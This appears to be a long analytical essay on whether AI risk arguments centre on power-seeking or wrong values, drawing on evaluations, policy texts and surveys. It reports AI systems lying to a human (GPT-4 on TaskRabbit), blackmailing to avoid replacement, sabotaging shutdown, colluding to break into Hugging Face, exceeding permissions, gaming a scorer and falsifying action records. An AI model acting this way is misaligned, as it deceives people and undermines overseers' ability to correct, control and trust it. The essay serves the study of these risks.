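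In the best-known example, GPT-4 asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 falsely claimed to be a person with a vision impairment. Prompted to think out loud, it had reasoned that it shouldn't reveal what it was. But GPT-4 was carrying out a task for ARC, which was testing whether it *could* gain resources and copy itself. Success wouldn't have shown that it would try to do so on its own.

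None of these tests contradicts Hadshar's finding. The questionnaires measured what models said, the games rewarded ambition, and ARC measured an ability that GPT-4 turned out to lack.

### Shutdown and its explanations

By 2025, models were capable enough for researchers to test how they would respond to threats of replacement or shutdown. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models had access to the email of an invented company, and some blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misalignment when it assessed whether AI agents would attempt harmful actions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes research on AI "scheming" more broadly, comparing it to the ape language studies of the 1960s and 1970s. It objects that many claims rest on anecdotes and that studies often lack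 hypotheses and control conditions, but it doesn't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future systems.

Shutdown experiments need controls because sabotage does not by itself show that a model has a goal of survival. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 model frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being instructed to allow the shutdown.

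Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected a simpler cause, which was that the instructions told the model both to finish the maths problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they varied the instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran each version 1,000 times, and counted how often the model went straight ahead with the shutdown.

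| Instructions about shutdown | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down only after finishing the maths problems | 100% |

The 7% figure sounds worse than it is because the team counted any other action as a failure to comply, including submitting the answers early or looking at a file, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The 100% figures don't rule out rare failures. If a model never fails in 1,000 attempts, its true failure rate is probably below about 0.3%.

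The fourth row is the hardest to explain if the model had a strong wish to survive. A threat to wipe and replace it should have made resistance more likely, but it complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting under the clearer instructions, in 500 attempts each. But the models may not have treated the threat as real. In the version with an advance warning, Gemini's output raised the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 89% of the episodes where it failed to comply.

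Palisade had also tried clearer instructions and found that some resistance to shutdown remained. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording and found that it reduced resistance less than their own did. They concluded that the models' behaviour depended so much on the wording that little could be learned from this experiment about any wish to survive. Palisade has since agreed that a drive to complete the task explains much of the resistance, and denies having claimed that the models had an overall motive to survive.

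One commenter thought that the Google DeepMind team had explained away the behavior people should worry about. Bostrom had expected machines to value survival as a means, not for its own sake, and these models resisted shutdown because it would stop them from finishing their work. The commenter thought that clear instructions had only outweighed this reasoning, and that nobody could write such an instruction for every harmful action that might help a more capable AI.

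One investigator replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt a task the model has just been given. In the general kind, training has made the model tend to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The experiment fits the narrow kind, and he saw no need to assume the general kind. The commenter rejected the distinction, arguing that a model that reasoned further would find that the same reasoning applied to many other tasks.

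The commenter is right that finishing a task is the kind of reason Bostrom had in mind, but the investigator is right that this experiment can't show how far the reasoning extends. The same act of sabotage could come from a model that resists only when instructions conflict or from one that resists across many tasks, even when instructions are clear. Developers can reduce the first kind of resistance by making their priorities clear, but the second is a much more serious problem.

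Later work has added possible explanations. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other AI models. The researchers suggested that the models might have learned a protective instinct from human data, might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or might feel "something resembling AI solidarity". None of these explanations involves a model wanting power for itself, but people could still end up with a system they can't easily switch off.

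### The break-in at Hugging Face

Evidence from outside the laboratory was still limited in mid-2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On hard tasks, AI agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete the work, or to appear to have completed it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. Hadshar's finding therefore still held nearly three years later, in a narrower form. Agents were taking access they shouldn't have had, but apparently to complete their immediate tasks.

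In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, examine the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They obtained private records from Hugging Face, and some agents later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

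Anyone with the right logs can see that the agents gained power, but it was much harder to find out why. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports an early explanation that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. Cotra had assumed this too before she read the transcripts. But the agents already had a way to produce the correct answers. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they mistakenly believed that the automated scorer would reject answers obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues judged that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked.

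For a more detailed picture, the investigators had AI systems label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
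| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

In the same labelling, around 60% of the agents had understanding or reaching the scorer as their *primary* motive, and roughly 30% had finding solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully. The third row is closest to what Bostrom predicted, since credentials and infrastructure are useful for many purposes. Two thirds of the agents seem to have had some interest in them, but usually alongside a more specific aim.

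Other behaviour fits the standard story less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs or ruin their chances of passing, because the results would help the other agents. Self-preservation comes first on Bostrom's list of shared means, but these agents were willing to give it up. Arguing that the group sought power even when individual agents lost it requires attributing a goal to the group, which is even harder to establish than the goal of one agent.

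The explanation that worked for the shutdown experiments is also less convincing here. The investigators found that agents often recognized the attack as outside the scope of their task, and they saw no case where an agent concluded that it was an intended part of the work. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked the group whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulative. Such inhibitions only rarely limited what the agents did.

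In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating people knew about six months earlier, the incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was thinking of the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their projects were and how much effort they put into deception. She worried that another jump of this size could motivate agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company and gradually gain control of it.

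One reader suggested that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do so. This doesn't refute Cotra, because instrumental convergence is about useful steps towards ordinary goals. The two views differ more over whether an agent would still have a use for stolen access after passing its test. It would if it wanted lasting influence, but not if it only wanted to pass. Many of the runs, including those of the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, so nobody could see what those agents would have done with their access after finishing.

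The investigation was also narrow. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at events from July 7 to July 13. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after that period. The agents' actions inside their developer's systems could be better evidence about lasting power than anything they did to Hugging Face. The investigators also had no mandate to study how training produced the behaviour.

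### From behaviour to objectives

Carlsmith's definition of misaligned power-seeking has three parts. The AI makes active efforts to gain or keep power, its designers didn't intend this, and the behaviour comes from problems with its objectives. Investigators can establish the first part from logs, and the designers can usually say whether they intended the behaviour. The third part requires a judgement about what the AI was trying to do. Wrong values were supposed to be hard to test for because they required this same judgement, so the newer framing shares that difficulty.

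On a broad reading, the Hugging Face break-in probably meets the definition. The agents gained access that nobody meant them to have because they prioritized a passing score over staying within the test's limits. If so, it is a public case of the kind Hadshar couldn't find. A narrower reading requires an AI to aim for power that outlasts its task, and nobody has shown that the agents did.

A supporter of the wrong-values account could cite the same incident as evidence. The agents appear to have pursued a high score instead of an honest solution, which is specification gaming on a very large scale. Observers have to know what OpenAI wanted to say this, but they don't need a theory of human values. Wrong values are therefore much harder to observe than power-seeking only if "wrong values" means values that would be wrong after idealized reflection, which no experiment could measure.

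Besides models' actions, researchers have one source of evidence about their motives, the reasoning that models write down as they work. Without it, people might still think the agents were after the answers. But this evidence is reliable only if models continue to reason honestly in writing. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of the agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The cases the researchers noticed were obvious small tests, and the agents seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning. Agents that wanted to mislead human investigators would have a motive to alter that reasoning too.

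Tests are most likely to catch an AI that seeks power clumsily or doesn't care who notices, unlike the system in Christiano's story about influence-seeking, which hides its aims. Cotra thought the agents in July were hardly trying to hide what they were doing from humans, and she wasn't sure there would be another warning as clear before it was too late. A very capable system that shows no sign of seeking power may be safe, or it may have recognized that it was being tested.

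A security team that finds an AI using stolen credentials can revoke them without knowing why the AI used them. Developers who want to prevent another incident do need to know why, because clearer instructions might help a model that misunderstood its task but wouldn't stop one that understands the rules and breaks them.

The prospect of testing may still have attracted people before there was anything to see. A DeepMind researcher came close to giving this reason in November 2022, when he explained why he preferred stories of deliberate deception. But in 2021 Carlsmith had explained his own choice by how hard a power-seeking AI would be to stop, not by how easy it would be to test.

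The ability to observe power-seeking helps explain why the framing lasted. From 2022 onwards, researchers could test each new generation of models for power-seeking, and every surprising result renewed the debate. But specification gaming had far more examples and was easier to demonstrate, so it would have become the central idea if ease of observation had been enough. OpenAI said it wanted to test GPT-4 for power-seeking because of the size of the danger, which people had learned about from arguments rather than experiments.

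## Was power-seeking easier to use in policy and persuasion?

A regulator can order a company to stop its AI from copying itself to outside computers, and an inspector can check the company's logs for compliance. An order to give the AI good values is much harder to enforce. Officials would first have to decide whose values count, and those in Brussels, Beijing and Sacramento might disagree. Even if they agreed, they couldn't yet check whether the AI had those values. Power-seeking might therefore have become the central idea because it suited policymakers, and perhaps also because audiences accepted it more easily than a claim about the fragility of value.

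The contrast is real but easy to overstate. Developers can write down the values they want a model to have, as Anthropic does in its constitution, and outsiders can compare the model's behaviour with that document. Rules about power also require judgement. A company that uses an AI to trade shares wants it to acquire money, so a rule has to separate the power an AI may gain from the power it may not. The usual answer is to allow whatever power the people in charge have authorized. This avoids a debate about ethics but leaves open who should be in charge.

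If people began to focus on power-seeking because it was easier to use in policy, official texts should have used the idea before researchers changed their emphasis, or at about the same time. If they did so because it was easier to use in persuasion, audiences should respond better to arguments about power than to arguments about values.

### The Beijing red lines

The clearest use of the idea of power-seeking in a semi-official text is in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. IDAIS, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, is a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The statement came out of the second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, the 24 signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs,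 and UK government officials. The scientists also presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

The signatories proposed five red lines, none of which concerns an AI's values. An AI should not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines. It should not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. Under the heading "Power Seeking", they wrote that no AI system "should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".

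The line on power-seeking is also the vaguest of the five. An inspector can check whether a person approved a copy, but what makes an increase in influence "undue" is much less clear. An AI assistant gains some influence every time another government department adopts it, and the statement contains no test for when that influence becomes too much.

The line on power-seeking also differs from those on copying, cyberattacks and deception in that it concerns what an AI actually does rather than what it is able to do. Developers can gather evidence that a model lacks an ability by giving it every opportunity and watching it fail, roughly as ARC did when it tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself. It is harder to show that a capable model won't seek power, because the model might behave well only when it suspects a test. Yet IDAIS wants developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems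 will not cross any of the lines, whether through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* calls for developers to demonstrate this to the authorities in their own countries.

The Beijing text therefore supports the claim that people find the notion of power-seeking useful when they write rules, but it gives less support to the claim that such rules are easy to check. Even here, the opening describes the general danger as risks from "misuse and loss of control", and power-seeking appears only as one item in the list.

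### Loss of control in laws and company rules

Laws and formal codes have mostly adopted the more general term "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, name three recent legal frameworks that address it: a California law, a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the EU's code for general-purpose AI.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code is voluntary and is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers of the most advanced models to test and secure them.

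The California law is the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly sets out its definition of catastrophic risk. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The AI model must also contribute to that harm in one of three ways:

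- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition doesn't mention power, but it covers much of what Bostrom feared. If an AI stole money to buy computers, the second item would cover it, and if it copied itself to a server its developer couldn't reach, the third would. However, the definition might not cover an AI that became rich through lawful trade and used the money to influence politicians, even though such an AI would have gained a great deal of power its designers never intended.

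The definition can also mostly be applied without identifying the AI's objectives. Elsewhere, the Act describes an AI model as a system that works towards "explicit or implicit objectives", but nobody has to know what they are to decide whether a model evaded control. For crimes, the comparison is with a human who did the same thing. Human theft usually requires intent, though, so a court might still have to consider something like a motive.

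The $1 billion threshold is a thousandth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, so the law is meant to apply long before AI systems disempower humanity. But it still leaves out a lot of misaligned power-seeking. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 carried out a cyberattack, which is on the law's list, but a break-in like theirs would count as a catastrophic risk only if people could foresee that it might contribute to harm on this scale.

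Company rules can be more explicit about causes. One AI developer's safety framework from August 2025 defines loss of control as the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible causes, including misalignment with human intent or values, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking. Several of these are close to Bostrom's shared means. The framework therefore includes both wrong values and power-seeking as possible causes of the same danger.

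| Text | Status | Words for the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement (2024) | Statement by scientists and officials | "Loss of control" in the opening; "Power Seeking" as one of five red lines |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Voluntary code | "Loss of control" |
| SB 53 (2025) | State law | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
| One developer's framework (August 2025) | Company policy | "Loss of control", with misaligned values and power-seeking among the possible causes |

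### Why the more general term suits rules better

"Power-seeking" describes what an AI is trying to do. An official can often establish that the people in charge have lost control of an AI without establishing its aim. A rule against evading control would apply to agents like those at Hugging Face whether they were trying to gain lasting influence or only to pass a test.

The more general term, "loss of control", also covers disasters in which no AI seeks power, such as those in Christiano's story about measurable goals and Yudkowsky's story about the Outcome Pump. Both stories belong to the wrong-values account.

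"Loss of control" overlaps with misaligned power-seeking, because an AI that evades its developer's control keeps power it was never meant to have. But the examples above show that the two terms don't cover the same cases, so one isn't just the official name for the other, and a drafter who wanted a rule about behaviour could choose either. Ease of use in policy therefore explains why officials preferred talking about control to talking about values, but not why researchers chose power-seeking.

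There is good evidence that people who propose rules want ones they can check. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" and warns that meaningful human control over AI will become harder to maintain. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* recommends clear red lines that, if crossed, would require the immediate shutdown of an AI system and all its copies. You can't shut down a system for having slightly wrong values without a way to detect them, so red lines of this kind have to be about what an AI does or could do.

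### Did policy come first?

The dates don't support the idea that policy started the change. Ngo and Carlsmith had both built their cases around power by April 2021. OpenAI discussed power-seeking in its GPT-4 system card almost two years later, the Beijing statement came a year after that, and the EU code and SB 53 followed in 2025.

No researcher seems to have given later usefulness in policy as a reason for choosing the idea of power-seeking, and Carlsmith gave a different reason. Researchers could still have chosen it because they hoped it would be useful there.

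The influence probably ran mostly from researchers to policy. Bengio signed the Beijing statement and later chaired one of the working groups for the European Commission's chapter on safety and security. People who knew the research well could therefore bring its vocabulary into official texts. This makes it unlikely that "loss of control" became the usual official term only because nobody involved had heard of power-seeking.

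### Which arguments do researchers find persuasive?

Persuasion could have mattered earlier than policy, since supporters of AI safety were trying to win over other researchers long before governments were interested. The most relevant early evidence doesn't suggest that power-seeking helped. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked roughly 28 machine-learning researchers, chosen at random from authors at three major conferences, to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. They then asked how much the researchers liked each introduction, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

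A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, came first of the eight. Stuart Russell's short essay *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014) came fifth, Christiano's talk on alignment research came sixth, and a recorded talk by Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last. In their comments, the researchers often said they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk. They wanted realism, empirical evidence and the views of other AI researchers.

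Carlsmith's low rating might therefore be a reaction to philosophy, to the subject of extinction or to an unfamiliar speaker, rather than to the idea of power-seeking. The researchers saw the authors' names, and one reader of the study suggested repeating it with the names swapped. Everyone also received the materials in the same order, with Carlsmith's fourth. Gates and Burns never asked how much each introduction changed people's minds about the risk. Other readers pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment, so people may have liked them because there was little to dispute.

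Gates had also interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers in February and March 2022, and those interviews come closer to a direct comparison. Gates asked them about two arguments involving an imaginary AI chief executive. In the argument about wrong goals, its designers ask it to maximize profit without exploiting people or causing side effects, but they can't translate everything they want into something it can optimize. In the argument about instrumental convergence, the AI leaves information out of a memo to get people's approval, because they might shut it down and spoil its plans.

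Of the 95 researchers who responded to the first argument, 55 (about 58%) accepted it at some point in the conversation. Of the 91 who responded to the second, 55 (about 60%) did. The usual objections to the second were that developers wouldn't design the AI's objective that way and that people or other AI systems would supervise the AI. The figures are rough because one person classified most of the answers, and researchers who accepted an argument but later rejected it still counted as accepting it. The first argument also makes a weaker claim than value fragility does. But if power-seeking had been much more persuasive in 2022, the interviews should have shown some sign of it.

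### What researchers knew by 2025

A later survey suggests that many AI experts didn't know the terms safety researchers use to discuss power-seeking. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most respondents were academics, and only about 9% were safety researchers. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, so the results might overstate how familiar AI experts are with these ideas.

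Field's abstract says that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but this doesn't match the detailed results. In those, 21% said they knew the idea well or knew a fair amount about it, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had at most heard of it. For coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want after idealized reflection, 8% knew at least a fair amount and 77% had at most heard of it.

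The comparison suggests that neither account had made its technical vocabulary widely known. It is weak evidence that power-seeking had become better known than the study of values, because Field deliberately chose the second term as an example of highly specialized knowledge. That term also names one proposed solution, while instrumental convergence is a general claim about what agents do.

In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI systems. That was more than twice the share who knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, so people can accept the idea without knowing its name. Of those who knew the term, 29% agreed that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the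 research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the difference doesn't show that learning the term changes anyone's mind. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was also weak, at −0.23, which means that one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

Field also tested persuasion directly by randomly giving each person one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, including Russell's essay, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that avoided the topic of existential risk. People rated Russell's essay most favourably, but none of the readings had a clear effect on their beliefs. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also wasn't designed to compare arguments about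 values with arguments about power.

Such a comparison would be hard to make with many of the arguments people actually use. The first argument on AI Impacts' list, for example, combines wrong values with gaining power, so a reader who found it convincing could be responding to either part. When people behind the list showed its arguments to about 500 Americans, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose by only about 1.3 percentage points. They also included a control argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it among the three most compelling, so these ratings may be a poor measure of whether an argument makes people more worried.

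Neither account seems to have made AI takeover the main worry of most researchers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey in which only 3% said they were most worried about advanced, out-of-control AI threatening human existence, compared with 11% for malicious use. This is compatible with Field's finding that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, since someone can worry about a danger without putting it first.

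Field's results also suggest that safety researchers and other experts disagree less about power-seeking than about whether people can switch off a misbehaving AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers gave an average score of 3.71 to the statement that self-preservation drives will emerge, and academics gave it 3.35. For the statement that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, the averages were 1.29 and 2.93, respectively. There were about ten safety researchers at most, so the exact figures mean little, but the second gap is more than four times the first. Many of the academics could accept that an AI would try to stay on and still see no great danger, because they expected someone to be able to switch it off.

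## What does the power-seeking framing leave out?

Many of the academics in Field's survey expected that people could switch off an AI that misbehaved. This wouldn't help much in some disasters where no AI is trying to stay on. Every system might be doing what its owner asked, or an AI might fail in a way that serves no goal. A defender of the power-seeking framing can reply that such disasters end with AI systems in power anyway, or that people could recover from them.

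### Good scores and bad results

In Christiano's first story in *What failure looks like*, people pursue what they can measure until they lose track of what they wanted. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* attributes this to uneven progress. Easily measured goals are already easier for people and their institutions to pursue, but the gap is much larger for machine learning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes a police force ten times better at reducing recorded complaints but only twice as good at reducing crime. Compared with money spent on reducing crime, money spent on reducing complaints now achieves five times as much as it did before, so a police chief with a fixed budget has more reason to spend it on complaints. At some point the cheapest way to reduce recorded complaints is to discourage people from making them.

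In the comments below his post, Christiano explained why this story contains no killer robots. He thinks developers could probably train an AI to act in ways that produce videos people would rate as acceptable, and that such an AI wouldn't kill anyone. But the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, and the facts that revealed the problem would be too complicated for people to understand.

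Carl Shulman, a researcher, replied that an AI trained this way might tamper with the camera, a failure Christiano had described himself. Shulman also doubted that the world could stay in this half-broken state for long. He thought people would either use fairly well-aligned AI to repair the damage or, if they could no longer repair it, lose nearly all control over the future. Christiano agreed that a machine takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year, but he thought people would already have missed their last chance to prevent it.

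Shulman's reply fits the end of the story into the power-seeking framing, but not its cause. While people could still act, researchers testing for power-seeking might find none, because the systems would be earning good scores by means that looked acceptable. The researchers would have to ask whether the scores still measured what people cared about, and that question comes from the wrong-values account.

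Another commenter, Wei Dai, suggested a case that fits the power-seeking framing even less well. Groups of people settle the universe with the help of AIs that do what they want, and each group builds its own utopia. Some of these utopias are terrible because the people who built them have the wrong values. Christiano classed this as a different problem from AI systems that don't try to do what people want.

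### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function.

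In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. People's work supplies goods and services and earns them the money to buy them. If AI does most work better and more cheaply than people, companies will have less reason to pay people, who will then have less influence, through their spending, over what companies make.

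Governments depend on people too. Those funded by oil revenue instead of their citizens' taxes can be less responsive to those citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar of governments funded by taxes on AI profits. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its population, but automated forces might not refuse. The spread of harmful ideologies used to be limited because it required living people, but AI systems could keep spreading an ideology that was destroying its human followers.

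Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If the state pays everyone an income from AI profits, people can still buy things, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. Companies and countries that insist on keeping humans in charge may lose to competitors that don't. In the milder outcome, people are comfortable but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, they can't afford land or energy because AI systems use both more profitably.

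All of this could happen while each AI follows its instructions. A company that lets an AI make its investment decisions intends the AI to have that power, so Carlsmith's definition of misaligned power-seeking doesn't apply, even though the result is the permanent disempowerment in his fifth premise. Kulveit and colleagues call the problem misalignment, but they apply the word to whole economies and states as well as to AI systems. They imagine an economy that devotes almost all its activity to calculations no human cares about, which is much like a universe of paperclips but doesn't require anyone to build a paperclip maximizer.

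The companies that lobby against regulation and the states that compete with each other are seeking power here, but developers can't solve the problem by building an AI that refuses to take power for itself. The more general official term, "loss of control", fits this scenario better. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes it under "gradual loss of control", which it describes as unintentional and not the work of any single agent. It concludes that much of the response would have to come after companies deploy AI, such as making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs. But a law like SB 53, under which the test is whether a model evaded the control of its developer or user, would miss the scenario, because it can happen without any model doing so.

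Some people who worry a lot about AI takeover doubt that gradual disempowerment is likely. One safety researcher, who puts the chance of a misaligned takeover at around 40%, thinks humans could lose power to AI without a takeover but doesn't expect it. If people had AI systems they could trust, they could ask those systems for warnings and help in coordinating. Kulveit and colleagues answer that noticing the problem may not be enough, because companies that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

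*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could cause a political revolt or an economic collapse that stops this progress before people have lost everything. *Gradual Disempowerment* is therefore better evidence that the mechanism could work than that it would continue until people had no influence left.

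### Failing without a goal

Both accounts of AI risk assume that a dangerous AI pursues something consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models fail this way or whether their failures are more like accidents.

They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30. If it keeps choosing the same wrong answer, its error comes from bias. If its answers vary from one attempt to the next, the error comes from variance. The two add up to the total:

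error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" is the share of the total that comes from variance. A model can make fewer errors than another and still be less coherent when it does fail, as these invented numbers show:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Stronger | 1 | 3 | 4 | 75% |

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the Qwen3 model on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors became less coherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions don't fully explain this, because long attempts at the same question were much less coherent than short ones, though about equally accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

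Model size had mixed effects on coherence. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest questions, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these models got larger, their consistent errors (bias) shrank faster than their inconsistent ones (variance).

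The average of four answers has about a quarter of the variance of a single answer. But once an AI has deleted a file or sent a payment, it can't average that action with other attempts. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents, and think it less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

Their results don't rule out the second kind of failure. Bias only means being wrong in the same direction each time, so a model that always makes the same arithmetic mistake has high bias without having a bad goal. The tasks also had clear right answers, and what the researchers rewarded differed little from what they wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry that when developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. They conclude that research on badly specified goals becomes more important, which is close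 to the oldest concern in the field.

The amount of harm each failure does also matters. If 99 failures in 100 are random and easy to repair, the remaining one could still be the most important. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 made many mistakes, but hundreds of them worked together on the attack.

Carlsmith's comparison with a plane crash also suggests a reply about accidents, which is that people can usually clean up after an AI that doesn't resist them. This is reasonable for most accidents, but an AI that mismanages a weapons system could do permanent damage within hours without seeking power.

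### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that many pessimists are too sure AI will seek power. As he describes their argument, developers train AI on a wide variety of tasks, and gaining power helps with many of them. The AI therefore learns a general tendency to seek power, or works out in each case that power would be useful, and eventually seeks power in the real world at humanity's expense.

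Amodei thinks the argument for power-seeking is a vague one about incentives that has been mistaken for a proof. He objects most to the assumption that an AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike motives and characters from the text they learn from. He believes later training mostly selects among these characters. It can also teach a model *how* to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out every step from the goal alone.

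Amodei still considers misalignment a real risk. He expects models to develop many strange behaviours, some of them persistent and destructive. A model trained on a lot of science fiction might come to expect AIs to rebel, and then rebel itself. It might decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it wins by eliminating everyone else. It might also develop a paranoid or violent personality. "None of these are power-seeking, exactly," he writes. He adds that a model could seek power simply because it has the personality of someone who enjoys being an evil mastermind.

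I think these examples change the motive more than the behaviour. A model that wanted to eliminate humanity for any of these reasons would probably have to gain power first, and Carlsmith's definition would cover that. But the motive matters for prevention, because developers who look only for a model that reasons from a goal to useful means could miss one that is acting out a character from a novel.

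In his reply, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls Amodei's description of the pessimists a straw man. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says the paperclip maximizer has one goal only to make the example easier to explain, and that a superintelligence that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would behave the same way. Mowshowitz adds that an AI guided by virtues or rules would also see the advantage of more power. He accepts that today's models are psychologically complex, but expects sufficiently advanced AI to "get over it" and act more or less optimally.

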